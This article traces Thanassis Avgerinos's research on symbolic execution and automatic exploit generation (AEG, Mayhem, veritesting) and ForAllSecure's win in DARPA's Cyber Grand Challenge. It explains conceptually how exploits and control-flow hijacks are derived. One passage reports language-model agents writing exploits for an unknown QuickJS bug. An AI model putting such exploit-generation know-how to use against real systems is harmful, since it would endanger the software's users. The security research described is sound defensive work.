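# Thanassis Avgerinos: from symbolic execution research at Carnegie Mellon to ForAllSecure and the University of Athens

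## Education in Athens and Pittsburgh, and the techniques Avgerinos learned to use (2004–2010)

Thanassis Avgerinos is a Greek computer scientist who works on programs that find security bugs in other programs. They co-founded the company ForAllSecure and helped build Mayhem, which won the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, the US defence research agency DARPA's contest between fully automatic hacking systems. They worked on one technique, symbolic execution, first in university research, then in the contest, and then in a commercial product. They are now an assistant professor at the University of Athens.

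Avgerinos studied electrical and computer engineering at the National Technical University of Athens from September 2004 to May 2009. They earned a diploma with a thesis on automatic code refactoring, supervised by Kostis Sagonas. In September 2009 they moved to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh as a research assistant in computer security under David Brumley. They received a master's degree there in May 2013 and finished a doctorate on symbolic execution in June 2014. These dates come from Avgerinos's own academic page.

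### Programs that rewrite programs

Refactoring means rewriting code to make it cleaner or faster without changing its behaviour. In September 2009 Sagonas and Avgerinos published two papers on tidier, a tool that does this automatically for Erlang, a programming language developed at the telecoms company Ericsson. *Automatic Refactoring of Erlang Programs* (Sagonas and Avgerinos, 2009) describes the tool's design and a method that they thought would carry over to other languages, such as Haskell. The companion paper, *Cleaning up Erlang Code is a Dirty Job but Somebody's Gotta Do It* (Avgerinos and Sagonas, 2009), reports on running tidier on nine open-source code bases, the largest of which was Erlang's own distribution, at about 1,240,000 lines.

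One of the repairs replaces a slow check for empty lists. Erlang programmers often check whether a list is empty by computing its length and comparing it with zero. This requires walking the whole list, so a function that repeats the check at every step takes time proportional to the square of the list's length. Tidier compares the list directly with the empty list instead, which makes the time proportional to the length. The two researchers found the slow check in the XML validator that ships with Erlang.

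Because tidier runs without asking for approval, its designers adopted the rule that it "should never be wrong". It changes code only where it can establish that the code will behave the same, including any errors it raises. For example, one line in the Erlang distribution needlessly copies a list element by element. A human reader would delete the copying, but tidier leaves it because it would raise an error if the value were not a proper list, and the tool cannot rule that out.

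How much it can rule out depends on a type analysis, which infers from the surrounding code what kinds of value a variable can hold. This analysis looked at one function at a time. On the Erlang distribution, it provided enough information to replace 487 of 645 calls to a general-purpose size function with more specific ones, but only 68 of 577 loose numeric comparisons with exact ones.

Tidier analyzes a program to determine what is true on every possible run, though none of this early work was about security. The research in Pittsburgh centered on the same problem, usually without the source code.

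### Bugs, fuzzing and taint

Programmers write source code, which a compiler translates into binary code, the instructions that the processor executes. Many vendors ship only the binary. *BAP* (Brumley, Jager and colleagues, 2011) argues for analysing binary code directly because it is the code that will actually run and because the analyst does not need the source.

Many bugs just crash the program, and the user restarts it, but attackers can exploit others. If a program copies its input into a fixed-size region of memory without checking the length, a long input can overwrite adjacent memory. That memory may include the return address, which is where the processor continues when the current function ends. Whoever wrote the input can then choose what the machine does next. This is called a control-flow hijack, and an analyst can't tell from a crash alone whether one is possible.

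Fuzzing, the simplest way to look for bugs automatically, means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for crashes. It often misses bugs that only a few inputs trigger. Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley (2010), in *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis*, give a program that doubles a 32-bit input, adds one, and fails if the result minus five equals fourteen. The inputs 9 and 2,147,483,657 both trigger the failure, the second because 32-bit arithmetic wraps around, though the paper counts only one such input. A fuzzer that picks inputs at random has about one chance in two billion of triggering the failure on each attempt.

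Taint analysis tracks outside input through a running program. It marks every value that comes from the user and every value computed from a marked one. In another example from the same paper, the program reads 20, doubles it to get 40, adds 5 to get 45, and jumps to address 45. Both 40 and 45 are marked because they were computed from the input, so a monitor that forbids jumps to marked addresses stops the program before an outsider can control where it goes next.

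### Symbolic execution, worked through

Symbolic execution dates from the mid-1970s. The analyst runs a program on a symbol that stands for every input at once, instead of on one input. *A Survey of Symbolic Execution Techniques* (Baldoni, Coppa and colleagues, 2018) explains that, for each path, the engine keeps the next statement, a table that gives each variable as an expression over the input symbols, and a formula that collects the conditions met so far. An assignment changes the table. At a branch, the engine makes two copies of the state and adds the condition to one copy's formula and its negation to the other's.

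Take a small program whose input x is a whole number from 0 to 255:

```
read x
y = 2 * x
if x > 10:
    y = y + 6
if y == 50:
    crash
```

Two branches give four candidate paths, each with its own path formula. The engine passes the formulas to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist.

| Path formula | A solver's answer | Result |
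|---|---|---|
| x > 10 and 2x + 6 = 50 | x = 22 | crash |
| x > 10 and 2x + 6 ≠ 50 | x = 11 | normal end |
| x ≤ 10 and 2x = 50 | no solution | path cannot occur |
| x ≤ 10 and 2x ≠ 50 | x = 0 | normal end |

The answer x = 22 is a test case that anyone can feed to the real program to make it crash. The third row is also useful, because it lets the engine stop exploring that path.

A variant called concolic execution, from "concrete" and "symbolic", starts with an ordinary run of the program. For example, the tool runs the program on x = 11 and records the path formula, shown in the second row. It then negates the last condition to get the formula in the first row, from which the solver produces 22. Microsoft has used tools of this family around the clock since 2008. Baldoni and colleagues report that these tools found nearly 30% of all the bugs that file fuzzing turned up during the development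 of Windows 7, and that other methods had missed these bugs.

Each branch can double the number of paths, so n branches give up to 2^n paths. The total is lower when some conditions exclude each other, as in the third row. When the conditions are independent, three branches give 8 paths and thirty give more than a billion. Loops add to the total because each pass through a loop counts as another branch. A loop that tests 100 input bytes one after another can produce 2^100 paths, a number with 31 digits. This problem is called path explosion, and much of Avgerinos's later research deals with it.

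### The 2010 paper

By 2010 security researchers were using taint analysis and symbolic execution to study malware, generate tests and build filters against attacks. Their papers focused on these applications and mostly left out the exact algorithms, so newcomers kept running into the same limitations and rediscovering the same tricks. Schwartz and two colleagues, with Avgerinos as second author, described the algorithms in a paper they presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2010. The paper introduces no new tool and reports no experiment.

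The paper begins with a language small enough to define in one short table. It has assignments, memory reads and writes, jumps, conditional jumps and assertions, and its only values are 32-bit numbers. Each kind of statement has a rule for how the statement changes the variables, the memory and the position in the program. Together these rules define what it means to run a program, and both analyses are made by modestly changing these rules.

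For taint analysis each value v becomes a pair ⟨v, t⟩, where t records whether v depends on outside input. If two values carry marks t₁ and t₂, their sum carries t₁ ∨ t₂ ("t₁ or t₂"). For symbolic execution, reading input yields a fresh symbol, and the rules gain a path formula Π that starts out as "true". When the program reaches a branch on condition e, the two continuations carry

Π ∧ (e = 1) and Π ∧ (e = 0),

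where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A reader could build a working analyser from these rules.

The rest of the paper covers what goes wrong. In taint analysis, it is hard to decide which values to mark. Suppose a program uses an input byte to look up an address in a table and then jumps there. If a value read from memory is marked only when the stored value was already marked, the table entry stays unmarked, and an attacker who controls the byte can control where the program jumps without being detected. If everything read through a marked address is also marked, the analysis raises false alarms. tcpdump, a common tool for inspecting network traffic, legitimately picks its printing routine this way, so nearly every run would set off the alarm.

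One variable can also reveal information about another without receiving any data from it. If a program sets y to 1 only when x equals 1, then y reveals something about x, but an analysis of a single run cannot detect the link. Alarms can also come late, because a monitor that checks jumps detects an overwritten return address only when the function returns. By then the program may already have altered files or sent data over the network.

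Symbolic execution has its own difficulties. When a memory address depends on the input, a read could touch almost any cell, so researchers must either pass all the possibilities to the solver or make simplifying assumptions that may be false. Calls to the operating system have effects outside the program, which researchers usually model by hand. The order in which the engine explores paths also matters. In the paper's example, a loop continues while 3ⁿ + 4ⁿ = 5ⁿ, with n as input. Only n = 2 satisfies the equation, but the engine works without that fact and can keep unrolling the loop unless someone sets a limit.

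Even one path can produce an enormous formula. If x starts as a symbol s and the program executes x := x + x three times, naive substitution produces a sum of eight copies of s, and each further execution doubles the number of copies. Giving every intermediate result its own name (x₁ = x₀ + x₀, x₂ = x₁ + x₁ and so on) fixes this, because the formula then grows by one short equation per step. The exponential number of paths has no such simple fix, but the authors suggest easing the problem with parallel hardware, caching of solver answers and more compact ways to generate formulas.

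The paper became a standard introduction, probably because it combined exact definitions with practical warnings. Avgerinos's University of Athens page lists it among their selected publications as an introduction to key techniques, with more than 1,000 citations. Course notes from the University of Maryland describe it as a "systemization of knowledge" paper, one that organizes existing work. In *A Critical Review of Dynamic Taint Analysis and Forward Symbolic Execution*, Asankhaya Sharma of the National University of Singapore judged it a good survey of existing techniques. The full title ends "(but might have been afraid to ask)", and on the slides for the May 2010 talk the authors joked that they had been trying to overflow the title field on the conference's submission server.

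### Reading binaries: BAP and TIE

The toy language of 2010 left out most of the complexity of real machine code. BAP, the Binary Analysis Platform that Brumley, Ivan Jager, Avgerinos and Edward Schwartz presented in July 2011, handles that complexity by translating machine instructions into a simple intermediate language. Their example of the problem has three instructions, which add two numbers, shift the result left, and jump if the carry flag is set. The carry flag is one of six one-bit values that the processor updates as a side effect of arithmetic. Translating the first instruction as "ebx = eax + ebx" omits these flags, which makes it impossible to determine when the jump happens. The shift is harder to translate because the carry flag keeps its value from the addition if the number moves zero places, and otherwise takes the last bit shifted out.

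BAP, the group's third attempt, writes out every such effect as an explicit statement. Their first tool, asm2c, turned machine code into C and left the side effects hidden. The second, Vine, exposed them but had no formal definition of its language, and writing one for BAP revealed several bugs in Vine.

Because BAP made side effects explicit, analyses could be short. The core of its symbolic executor took 250 lines. Brumley and colleagues routinely solved formulas of hundreds of megabytes that covered hundreds of thousands of instructions. In one set of experiments, simplifying the code first made generating and solving formulas 4.5 times as fast overall, and the solver could then handle 81% of the formulas it had previously failed to solve. BAP supported only part of the x86 and ARM instruction sets and did not support floating-point arithmetic. The group could not prove the x86 translation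 correct because no formal definition of the instructions existed, so they tested it against real processors on random cases.

Compilation also discards data types. In source code a variable may be a signed number, an unsigned number or a pointer to text, but in binary code it is just 32 bits in a register. *TIE* (Lee, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2011) recovers the types from how the code uses each value. TIE, which runs on BAP, first locates variables from patterns of memory access, then gives each one an unknown type and collects constraints on it. A signed division implies signed operands. A value passed to strlen, the standard C function that measures the length of text, must be a pointer to characters, and the result must be unsigned. TIE then solves the constraints together to find the most specific types that the code supports.

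This resembles tidier's type analysis, though JongHyup Lee is TIE's first author and the paper does not specify each author's contribution. The team tested TIE on 87 programs from coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands. They compared it with Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, and REWARDS, a research system that observes single runs. TIE made fewer outright errors than either and was up to 45% more precise, measured by how close its inferred types were to those in the original source.

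Bosamiya, Woo and Parno (2025) have since criticized that yardstick in *TRex*, because different source programs can compile to identical machine code. A function that doubles a number by multiplication and one that does it by counting in a loop can compile to the same code, and so can functions whose variables have different types. No tool can then determine which source was the original, so they argue that tools should aim for types that describe how the program behaves. By their own measure of output quality, their tool beat the widely used decompiler Ghidra on 123 of 125 binaries. The objection weakens the 45% figure more than the method, since Lee and colleagues already wanted to infer only what the binary supports.

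Avgerinos spent the summer of 2011 as an intern at Microsoft Research with Mariusz Jakubowski, Marcus Peinado and the eXtreme Computing Group. Avgerinos's page names the hosts but not the project. Peinado had worked on closely related problems and co-authored Bouncer, a 2007 system for blocking malicious inputs. The 2010 paper cites Bouncer for its method of finding what many path formulas have in common.

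## Automatic exploit generation, the first Mayhem and the doctoral thesis (2011–2014)

In February 2011, a few months before the Microsoft internship, Avgerinos published *AEG* (short for "automatic exploit generation") as first author, with Sang Kil Cha, Brent Lim Tze Hao and Brumley. *AEG* presents a system that finds a bug in a program and then proves that an attacker could use it, which the paper treats as a problem in logic.

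### An exploit as the solution to a formula

Ordinary program verification tries to show that no input can break a safety rule. The group turned the task round and asked a solver for an input that breaks one in a way an attacker could use. They wrote the condition as

Π_bug(ε) ∧ Π_exploit(ε) = true,

where ε is the input. Π_bug is the path formula up to the point where the program breaks a safety rule, for example by writing past the end of a buffer. Π_exploit expresses the attacker's goal: the program must jump to a place the attacker has chosen, and the attacker's instructions must be there, intact. Many inputs satisfy only the first formula and merely crash the program. Any input that satisfies both is an exploit by construction. If the solver finds none, the tool goes back to looking for bugs.

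Π_exploit depends on details that source code doesn't contain. If a program copies 12 bytes into a buffer declared as 10 bytes long, the source has a bug, but the compiler may have reserved 16 bytes, which would make the bug harmless. AEG therefore used two versions of each program. It searched for bugs in a form close to the source, where variables and buffers are still visible. It then ran the real binary on a crashing input and recorded the memory layout. From this it built the combined formula, solved it, and ran the program again to check that the exploit worked.

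### Where to search first

Path explosion makes it impossible to check every path for exploits. The group's main solution was preconditioned symbolic execution, which adds an assumption about the input before the search starts and drops every path that contradicts it. For example, a loop might copy a string of up to 42 bytes into a 20-byte buffer. Ordinary symbolic execution follows a separate path for each possible length of the string, even though short strings cannot overflow the buffer. If the tool assumes that the string has the maximum length, one path covers the loop.

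The paper gives formulas for how much each kind of assumption saves. The third column below applies them to a program with ten branches that depend on the input, a loop that copies up to 100 bytes, and ten more branches. The last column shows how many of the paper's 16 exploits came from each kind.

| Assumption | What the tool takes as given | Paths in the example | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | about 105 million | 4 |
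| Known length | the input has its maximum length | about 1 million | 6 |
| Known prefix | the first 5 bytes | about 3 million | 5 |
| Complete input | every byte | 1 | 1 |

An assumption that is too narrow rules out the exploits along with everything else, so the choice matters.

AEG then used two rules of thumb to choose which of the remaining paths to try first. The first was to prioritize paths where it had already found a bug, on the theory that a programmer who has made one mistake about buffer sizes will soon make another. Most tools stopped at the first bug on a path. In a program called tipxd, this rule led AEG past a harmless one-byte error to an exploitable one shortly after it. The second rule was to run loops as many times as possible, because tools that aim to cover a lot of code usually stop loops after a few iterations and miss overflows that need hundreds.

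AEG produced 16 working exploits for 14 open-source programs, in just under two minutes on average. Two of the exploits used previously unknown bugs, in the programs expect and htget. KLEE, the symbolic executor on which the group built AEG, found only one of the exploited bugs by itself.

The group had picked the 14 programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't show how often AEG would succeed on a program chosen at random. AEG generated ten of the exploits without help, but a person had to supply part of the input for the other six, such as the "@" sign that a mail program expects. Exploiting either of the new bugs required control over the program's environment variables, which are settings it inherits from whoever starts it, and Avgerinos and colleagues conceded that most attacks of this kind were "not terribly exciting".

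### Objections from people who wrote exploits

The paper was online by December 2010, and professional exploit writers disliked it. On dailydave, a security mailing list hosted by the company Immunity, a post signed dave said that the paper "automates some trivial exploitation problems" and then announces that the world has changed. The sentence that caused the most offence was the introduction's claim that practical AEG "fundamentally changes the perceived capabilities of attackers". The post also mocked the age of the programs in which the paper reported new bugs, but it named iwconfig, a wireless utility, instead of htget.

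Sean Heelan had written a master's thesis on the same problem and by then worked at Immunity. In *Misleading the Public for Fun and Profit*, Heelan (2010) accused the group of overstating the practical impact of their work. He argued that any fuzzer could find the bugs, and that students in Immunity's most basic class, some of whom had never seen a debugger, wrote exploits of this quality within days.

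Heelan also disputed the claim by Avgerinos and colleagues that covering heap overflows would be a "straight-forward extension". The heap is the region from which a program requests memory as it runs, and in practice an attacker must first make the program arrange that memory in a useful way, a step missing from the paper. To repair data damaged by an overflow, AEG wrote back values recorded in an earlier run. Heelan objected that many of those values are addresses, which change from one run to the next.

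Replying on the list, Julien Vanegue (2010) called the paper high-quality formal research by people who were "under-educated in the area of exploitation", but doubted that industry experts could have produced the formal part. The Carnegie Mellon group invited Heelan to call or visit. Heelan reported emailing them the technical points, declining a phone call because such details get lost in conversation, and hearing nothing more.

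### How the objections have fared

The group's later papers addressed some of these limitations. AEG had not tried to get past two defences that operating systems already had. Data execution prevention stops the processor from running instructions stored in memory that the program can write to. Address space layout randomisation moves code and data to unpredictable places. In August 2011 Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley published Q, which takes an exploit that works on an undefended system and rebuilds it to get past both defences. Q reuses fragments of the program's own code that the system has left at a fixed address. In *Automatic Exploit Generation*, a 2014 article in Communications of the ACM, Avgerinos, Cha, Rebert, Schwartz, Maverick Woo and Brumley wrote that Q had worked for most Windows and Linux programs with at least 20 kilobytes of such code.

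The article is much more modest than the 2011 paper. It describes the problem as "far from being solved" and says the research cannot yet produce "weapons-grade exploits" for arbitrary programs. Heap overflows, which the 2011 paper presented as a straightforward extension, now "pose difficult challenges". The authors cite a 2012 paper by Vanegue, Heelan and Rolf Rolles as an example of pessimism about the field. They agree with its points about scale but say they are more optimistic.

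Heelan returned to the subject for a doctorate in 2016 and found most of the gaps still open. Heelan's *Greybox Automatic Exploit Generation for Heap Overflows in Language Interpreters* lists them. Almost all systems still dealt with overflows on the stack, where a program keeps its return addresses. Nobody was working on browsers, language interpreters or operating system kernels, or dealing with randomised addresses inside an exploit generator. Q is a partial exception on randomised addresses, but it was a separate tool, and the group never reported connecting it to the others.

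Heelan considered the most serious flaw to be the design of these systems, which found a crashing input and tried to turn it into an exploit in one step by rewriting some of its bytes. A human exploit writer usually discards most of the crashing input and writes something closer to a program, with several stages. This criticism also applies to the 2011 formula, since Π_bug ties the exploit to the path that led to the bug.

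Language models have since handled much of the list. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter. Heelan enabled a range of modern defences and, in some scenarios, required the agents to handle an unknown heap layout. The agents wrote more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. These agents were given the bug, whereas AEG had to find its own, but models can also find bugs. Heelan had already used OpenAI's o3 to find a remotely exploitable one in the Linux kernel.

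So the critics were right about what AEG could do in 2011. The group's larger claim, that automation would change what attackers can do, now looks sound, but because of a different technique.

### Mayhem in 2012

AEG needed source code. At a hacking contest in 2010, the group worked around this by running a decompiler on the contest's binary and giving AEG the output with a few corrections. AEG produced an exploit in under a minute. The group's next system, the first Mayhem, worked directly on binaries. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* presented this research prototype in May 2012. Cha was the first author, followed by Avgerinos, Alexandre Rebert, who later co-founded ForAllSecure, and Brumley.

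The prototype consists of two programs that run side by side. The client runs the target on the processor at normal speed, with taint analysis. When it reaches a branch or jump that depends on outside input, it pauses and sends the instructions to the server. The server executes them symbolically, uses an SMT solver to find which branches are possible, and sends back the one to follow. In a sample of 24 Linux programs, more than 95% of instructions did not operate on outside input. Running those directly on the processor made the analysis about eight times as fast.

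Earlier tools explored program paths either offline or online. Offline tools follow one path per run, so they need little memory, but they restart the program for each new path. Online tools keep the state of every open path in memory, which avoids these restarts but can exhaust memory. Mayhem begins online. When memory reaches a limit, it saves the path formulas of some waiting paths to disk and discards the rest of their state. To resume a path later, it solves the saved formula to find an input, then runs the program on that input at normal speed up to the same point. Mayhem doesn't have to repeat the slow symbolic execution because the resulting formula is already on disk.

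Cha and colleagues report that this made Mayhem 2 to 10 times as fast as offline execution. The factor of 10 comes from an hour-long test on MiniShare, a Windows program. Part of the gain came from how they built the tool. In a related test on the Unix command echo, exploring every path took 1,400 seconds offline and 25 seconds online. Repeated execution accounted for only about a quarter of the offline time. Most of the difference came from a cache of translated code, which worked far better when everything stayed within one run.

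The other new technique handles memory addresses that depend on the input, a problem the 2010 paper with Schwartz had left open. For example, a program might convert text to lower case by looking up each character in a 256-entry table. Many tools picked one entry, which is fast but excludes every exploit that needs a different character. Passing every possibility to the solver overloaded it.

Mayhem's index-based memory model picks a single address for each write but allows a read to have several possible addresses. For each read, it uses the solver to find the lowest and highest possible address and copies only that stretch of memory into the formula. If the stretch has 1,024 entries or more, it picks a single address instead. It then looks for runs of entries that fit a straight line. In a table that converts characters to lower case, codes 65 to 90 are capital letters and map to themselves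 plus 32, and all other codes map to themselves, so three short rules replace 256 entries. On one web server, caching and other shortcuts in the search for the address range cut the number of solver queries from 217,179 to 242.

Mayhem demonstrated 29 exploitable vulnerabilities, 22 in Linux programs and 7 in Windows programs. Two were previously undocumented. Without the memory model, it found no exploit for 12 of the 29 even after several hours, including all the Windows programs. As with AEG, the test set consisted mostly of known bugs, and in 10 cases Mayhem started from an input that already crashed the program. On programs that both could handle, Mayhem took 3.4 times as long as AEG on average, because binary code has no variables or functions to guide the search. It supported only about 30 Linux system calls and could not analyse programs whose threads interact.

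A later experiment gives a better idea of how Mayhem performed on programs that had not been chosen for their bugs. For the 2014 magazine article, Avgerinos and colleagues ran a crude fuzzer for 13 minutes on all 1,168 programs in one directory of a Debian Linux installation and found 52 distinct bugs. They established by hand that five of these allowed a control-flow hijack. Mayhem produced exploits for four of the five, each in under half a minute. It missed the fifth because the solver could not handle a formula containing one redundant condition. When they deleted the condition, Mayhem produced an exploit in less than five seconds. Mayhem's positive results were therefore reliable, since each came with a working exploit, but its failure to produce an exploit did not show that a bug was safe.

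The 2012 paper won a Test of Time award in 2022, ten years after publication.

### Veritesting

Mayhem managed its paths better than earlier tools but still had to follow them one by one. In *Enhancing Symbolic Execution with Veritesting*, Avgerinos, Rebert and colleagues (2014) give a short program that this approach handles badly. It reads 100 bytes, counts how many are the letter B, and crashes if the count is exactly 75. About 2^78 of its 2^100 paths lead to the crash, so a path chosen at random has roughly a one in four million chance of reaching it. KLEE, Mayhem and two other tools failed to find the crash within an hour.

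Veritesting found it in 47 seconds by merging the paths. Instead of splitting in two at each byte, it keeps a single state and writes both possibilities into the counter's value:

c₀ = 0

cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ + (1 if byte i is "B", otherwise 0), for i from 0 to 99

c₁₀₀ = 75

These equations describe all the paths to the crash, and the solver has to find only one set of bytes that fits.

Researchers in program verification had merged paths before, but their methods work poorly on real programs, because a formula cannot easily describe a call to the operating system or a jump whose target is unknown. Veritesting follows single paths until it meets a branch that depends on the input. It then analyzes the code ahead and merges the paths through it up to the next system call, unknown jump or end of the function, where it goes back to following single paths.

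Veritesting produces formulas that are harder to solve. In tests on 1,023 Linux programs, the share of time spent in the solver rose from 19% to 63%, and the share of analyses that ran out of time rose from 1.2% to 6.4%. Results still improved on average. The tool found 148 bugs with veritesting and 76 without it, and ran 40% of the code instead of 35%. Coverage rose in 446 programs and fell in 206. The improvement also depended on storing each repeated expression only once, a refinement of the naming trick in the 2010 paper. In a shorter test without this refinement, veritesting covered less code than the ordinary method.

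The paper won an ACM distinguished paper award at ICSE 2014, a leading software engineering conference. Avgerinos is again the first author, followed by Rebert, Cha and Brumley. Carnegie Mellon's patent application for the method lists Avgerinos, Rebert and Brumley as the inventors. Avgerinos was also the third author, after Rebert and Cha, of a 2014 paper on selecting the starting inputs for fuzzing.

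### Counting bugs in Debian

Avgerinos's doctoral thesis, *Exploiting Trade-offs in Symbolic Execution for Identifying Security Bugs* (2014), brings these systems together. The first part covers exploit generation from source and binary code, and the second covers veritesting. The thesis's best-known result is a test of 33,248 binaries from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, which found 11,687 bugs and led to 202 fixes.

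According to the conference paper, Avgerinos and colleagues ran the binaries on a cluster of 100 virtual machines, spending less than 15 minutes on each program per experiment. In about 9,500 of the binaries, the tool never reached a branch that depended on the program's input, so it had nothing to explore. In the rest, it caused more than 2.3 million crashes. To avoid counting the same bug repeatedly, the researchers counted one bug for each distinct stack hash, a fingerprint of the chain of function calls in progress when the program failed.

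The figure of 11,687 is therefore an estimate, since one bug reached by two routes may produce two fingerprints, and two different bugs may share one. In notes on *Enhancing symbolic execution with veritesting*, Reid calls this kind of sorting "approximate and inconsistent" and has the same reservation about the paper's estimated cost of $0.28 per bug. The magazine article, published a few months before the conference paper, gives a total of more than 13,000 without explaining the count.

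Most of these bugs were also not security holes, as far as the group could tell. The input overwrote a saved return address in 224 cases, and the group confirmed working exploits for 152, or 1.3% of all the bugs.

The thesis and the conference paper give the same numbers of binaries and bugs but different numbers of fixes, with 162 in the paper. The numbers probably differ because the university's repository dates the thesis to August 2014 and Debian's maintainers were still working through the reports. The group spent more time finding the right developer for each bug and responsibly disclosing the dangerous ones than on anything else. By the time of the conference paper, they had reported only 1,043 crashes, and the maintainers had reproduced every one they tried.

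## Founding ForAllSecure and winning the Cyber Grand Challenge (2012–2016)

Avgerinos, Brumley and Rebert founded ForAllSecure to continue their research outside the university, but sources differ on when. Carnegie Mellon University's *Protecting the World's Software* gives the year as 2012. On an academic page from about 2014, Avgerinos mentions having just finished a doctorate and started the company, and lists "Founder and Developer" as a job from July 2014. The company probably existed on paper from 2012, while all three were still at the university, and became Avgerinos's full-time work in 2014.

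The name Mayhem is older than ForAllSecure. In *The Story of Mayhem*, Mastilak (2021) dates it to 2011, when Avgerinos and Rebert were students who needed a name for their new tool. "We wanted a name for a system that 'breaks' programs," Avgerinos recalled. According to Mastilak, they took the idea from chaos engineering, a practice Netflix popularised that year, in which engineers deliberately disturb a running system to test whether it copes.

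### The contest

DARPA launched the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2013 to learn whether machines could find and fix security bugs in seconds. People still did this work largely by hand, and DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) cites estimates that a flaw went unrepaired for ten months on average. Each entrant had to build a cyber reasoning system, which finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. More than 100 teams signed up. The timing was lucky for ForAllSecure, because the contest paid for two years of research on what Rebert already saw as a product.

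The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA made for the competition. DECREE has only seven system calls for a symbolic executor to model, while Linux has more than 300. According to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), this removed much of the engineering work and greatly lowered the barrier to entry. DECREE ran on the ordinary x86 architecture, so the machine code was realistic.

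In the qualifying round, on 3 June 2015, each system received 131 unfamiliar programs with planted bugs and had 24 hours to crash and repair them. Price, Zhivich and colleagues explain in *House Rules* (2018) that they multiplied the marks for attack, defence and availability instead of adding them, so that nobody could win by doing only one thing well, and a team that found every bug but repaired none scored zero.

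The qualifying results show how much it mattered that patches not slow programs down. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) reports that the security firm's system found vulnerabilities in 65 programs and rewrote 94, yet came ninth and missed the final, which had seven places. Shellphish, a group of hackers from the University of California at Santa Barbara, qualified after crashing 42 programs and protecting 49 with patches that barely slowed them down.

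### Scoring the final

The final had 96 rounds of about four and a half minutes each. Every team ran its own copy of the same set of programs, usually 15 at a time, and attacked the copies that the other six were running. For each program in each round, a team scored

availability × security × evaluation × 100.

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and fell if a patched program failed functional tests or used over 5% more time or memory than the original. Security was 2 if no rival broke into the program that round and 1 if any did. Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the team broke into. The maximum was therefore 400 points, and a team that did nothing got 200 for a program that no rival broke into and 100 otherwise.

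To prove a break-in, an attacker now had to either crash the program with two processor registers holding values agreed in advance, including the one that determines which instruction runs next, or read four bytes from a secret region of memory. A crash alone no longer counted. The first kind of proof is a control-flow hijack without the harmful payload.

Installing a patch took the program offline for one round, during which it earned no points. Rivals could also download the patched program and look for remaining vulnerabilities, or copy the patch.

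Patching could therefore raise or lower a team's score. Suppose a program stays in play for 20 rounds and the team has no exploit for it. Unpatched, the program earns 4,000 points if nobody ever breaks in and 2,000 if somebody does so every round. With a perfect patch installed at the start, it earns 3,800 either way, so patching is worthwhile if the chance of such attacks is above 10%. If the patch stops the attacks but lowers the availability score by a tenth, the program earns 3,420, and the chance has to be above 29%. The systems also had to decide whether to patch without knowing the exact performance penalty, which DARPA kept secret.

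### How the 2016 system worked

The team described its system in *The Mayhem Cyber Reasoning System* (Avgerinos, Brumley and colleagues, 2018). Brumley also gave an account of the design in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018). The system kept the prototype's name and central technique, but the team wrote much of the rest from scratch.

The group had spent a decade publishing on symbolic execution. Brumley writes that while preparing for the contest, they found it was a mistake to look for a single best technique. Mayhem ran symbolic execution and fuzzing together and passed inputs between them. When the symbolic executor solved for an input that reached new code, the fuzzer could quickly try variations on it. Mayhem also searched around each crash for more bugs, much as AEG had kept exploring paths where it had already found a bug.

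Fuzzing made the final discovery for 67% of the bugs and symbolic execution for 33%. This split understates symbolic execution's contribution, because the fuzzer often started from a place that only the symbolic executor had reached. Still, fuzzing's share is striking, given that the team had spent much of its two years improving the symbolic executor.

Another component took the inputs Mayhem produced and tried to turn them into one of the two accepted proofs. Ned Williamson, who joined the project as a Carnegie Mellon student, worked on it.

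Mayhem made two kinds of patches by rewriting a program's binary code. The first kind, which did not require a known bug, hardened the whole program with general defences, such as checks that functions returned to the right place. The second added a safety check where a particular bug had occurred. As soon as a program arrived, Mayhem began generating test inputs and recording how the original program behaved on them. It replayed these inputs on each candidate patch to see whether anything had broken or slowed down, and could then choose among the tested patches.

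The last part was deciding what to do. Nobody had told the teams how many programs to expect, so Mayhem moved computing power towards the programs where it kept finding bugs. If a patch slowed a program by more than 5%, Mayhem might keep the original, with its bug, unless it detected signs of an attack. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, an episode of ForAllSecure's podcast, Rebert describes the clues it used. If Mayhem found a bug within seconds, rivals would probably find it too, so a patch made sense. A report that Mayhem's own copy of a program had crashed meant that somebody had found a bug, though perhaps not one they could exploit.

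The team assumed that some rivals would patch after any crash. When Mayhem could crash a program but not exploit it, it sent the crashing input anyway to try to make the other team waste a round on a repair.

### Mechanical Phish and the cost of patching

Shellphish's system, Mechanical Phish, found bugs in a similar way, using symbolic execution when its fuzzer got stuck. About a dozen people built it in just over three months. The two systems differed most in when they patched.

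Shellphish had considered patching a program only after finding an exploit for it, on the theory that rivals would find one at about the same time. A few hours before the start, they decided instead to install every acceptable patch as soon as it was ready, because their patches slowed programs down so little. Their system, Mechanical Phish, exploited 15 of the 82 programs in the final, more than any other system (the next best exploited 11), but came third. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues later recalculated the results and concluded that the original plan would have scored 271,506 points, enough for first place. That is less than 1,500 points above Mayhem's total, and it assumes that the other six systems would have played as they did. By the same method, Shellphish would have come second if they had never patched at all, so the patches clearly lowered their score a lot.

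### The final

The seven systems competed on 4 August 2016 in a Las Vegas hotel ballroom, on racks of servers with no outside connection. Nobody could touch them for almost ten hours. The pseudonymous blogger fuzyll extracted the scores from DARPA's raw data in *The Only Winning Move* (2016), and Davidson's *Autonomous Cyber Reasoning Systems* matches the teams to their systems.

| Team | System | Final score |
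|---|---|---|
| ForAllSecure | Mayhem | 270,042 |
| TECHx | Xandra | 262,036 |
| *A system that did nothing (estimate)* | | *258,500* |
| Shellphish | Mechanical Phish | 254,452 |
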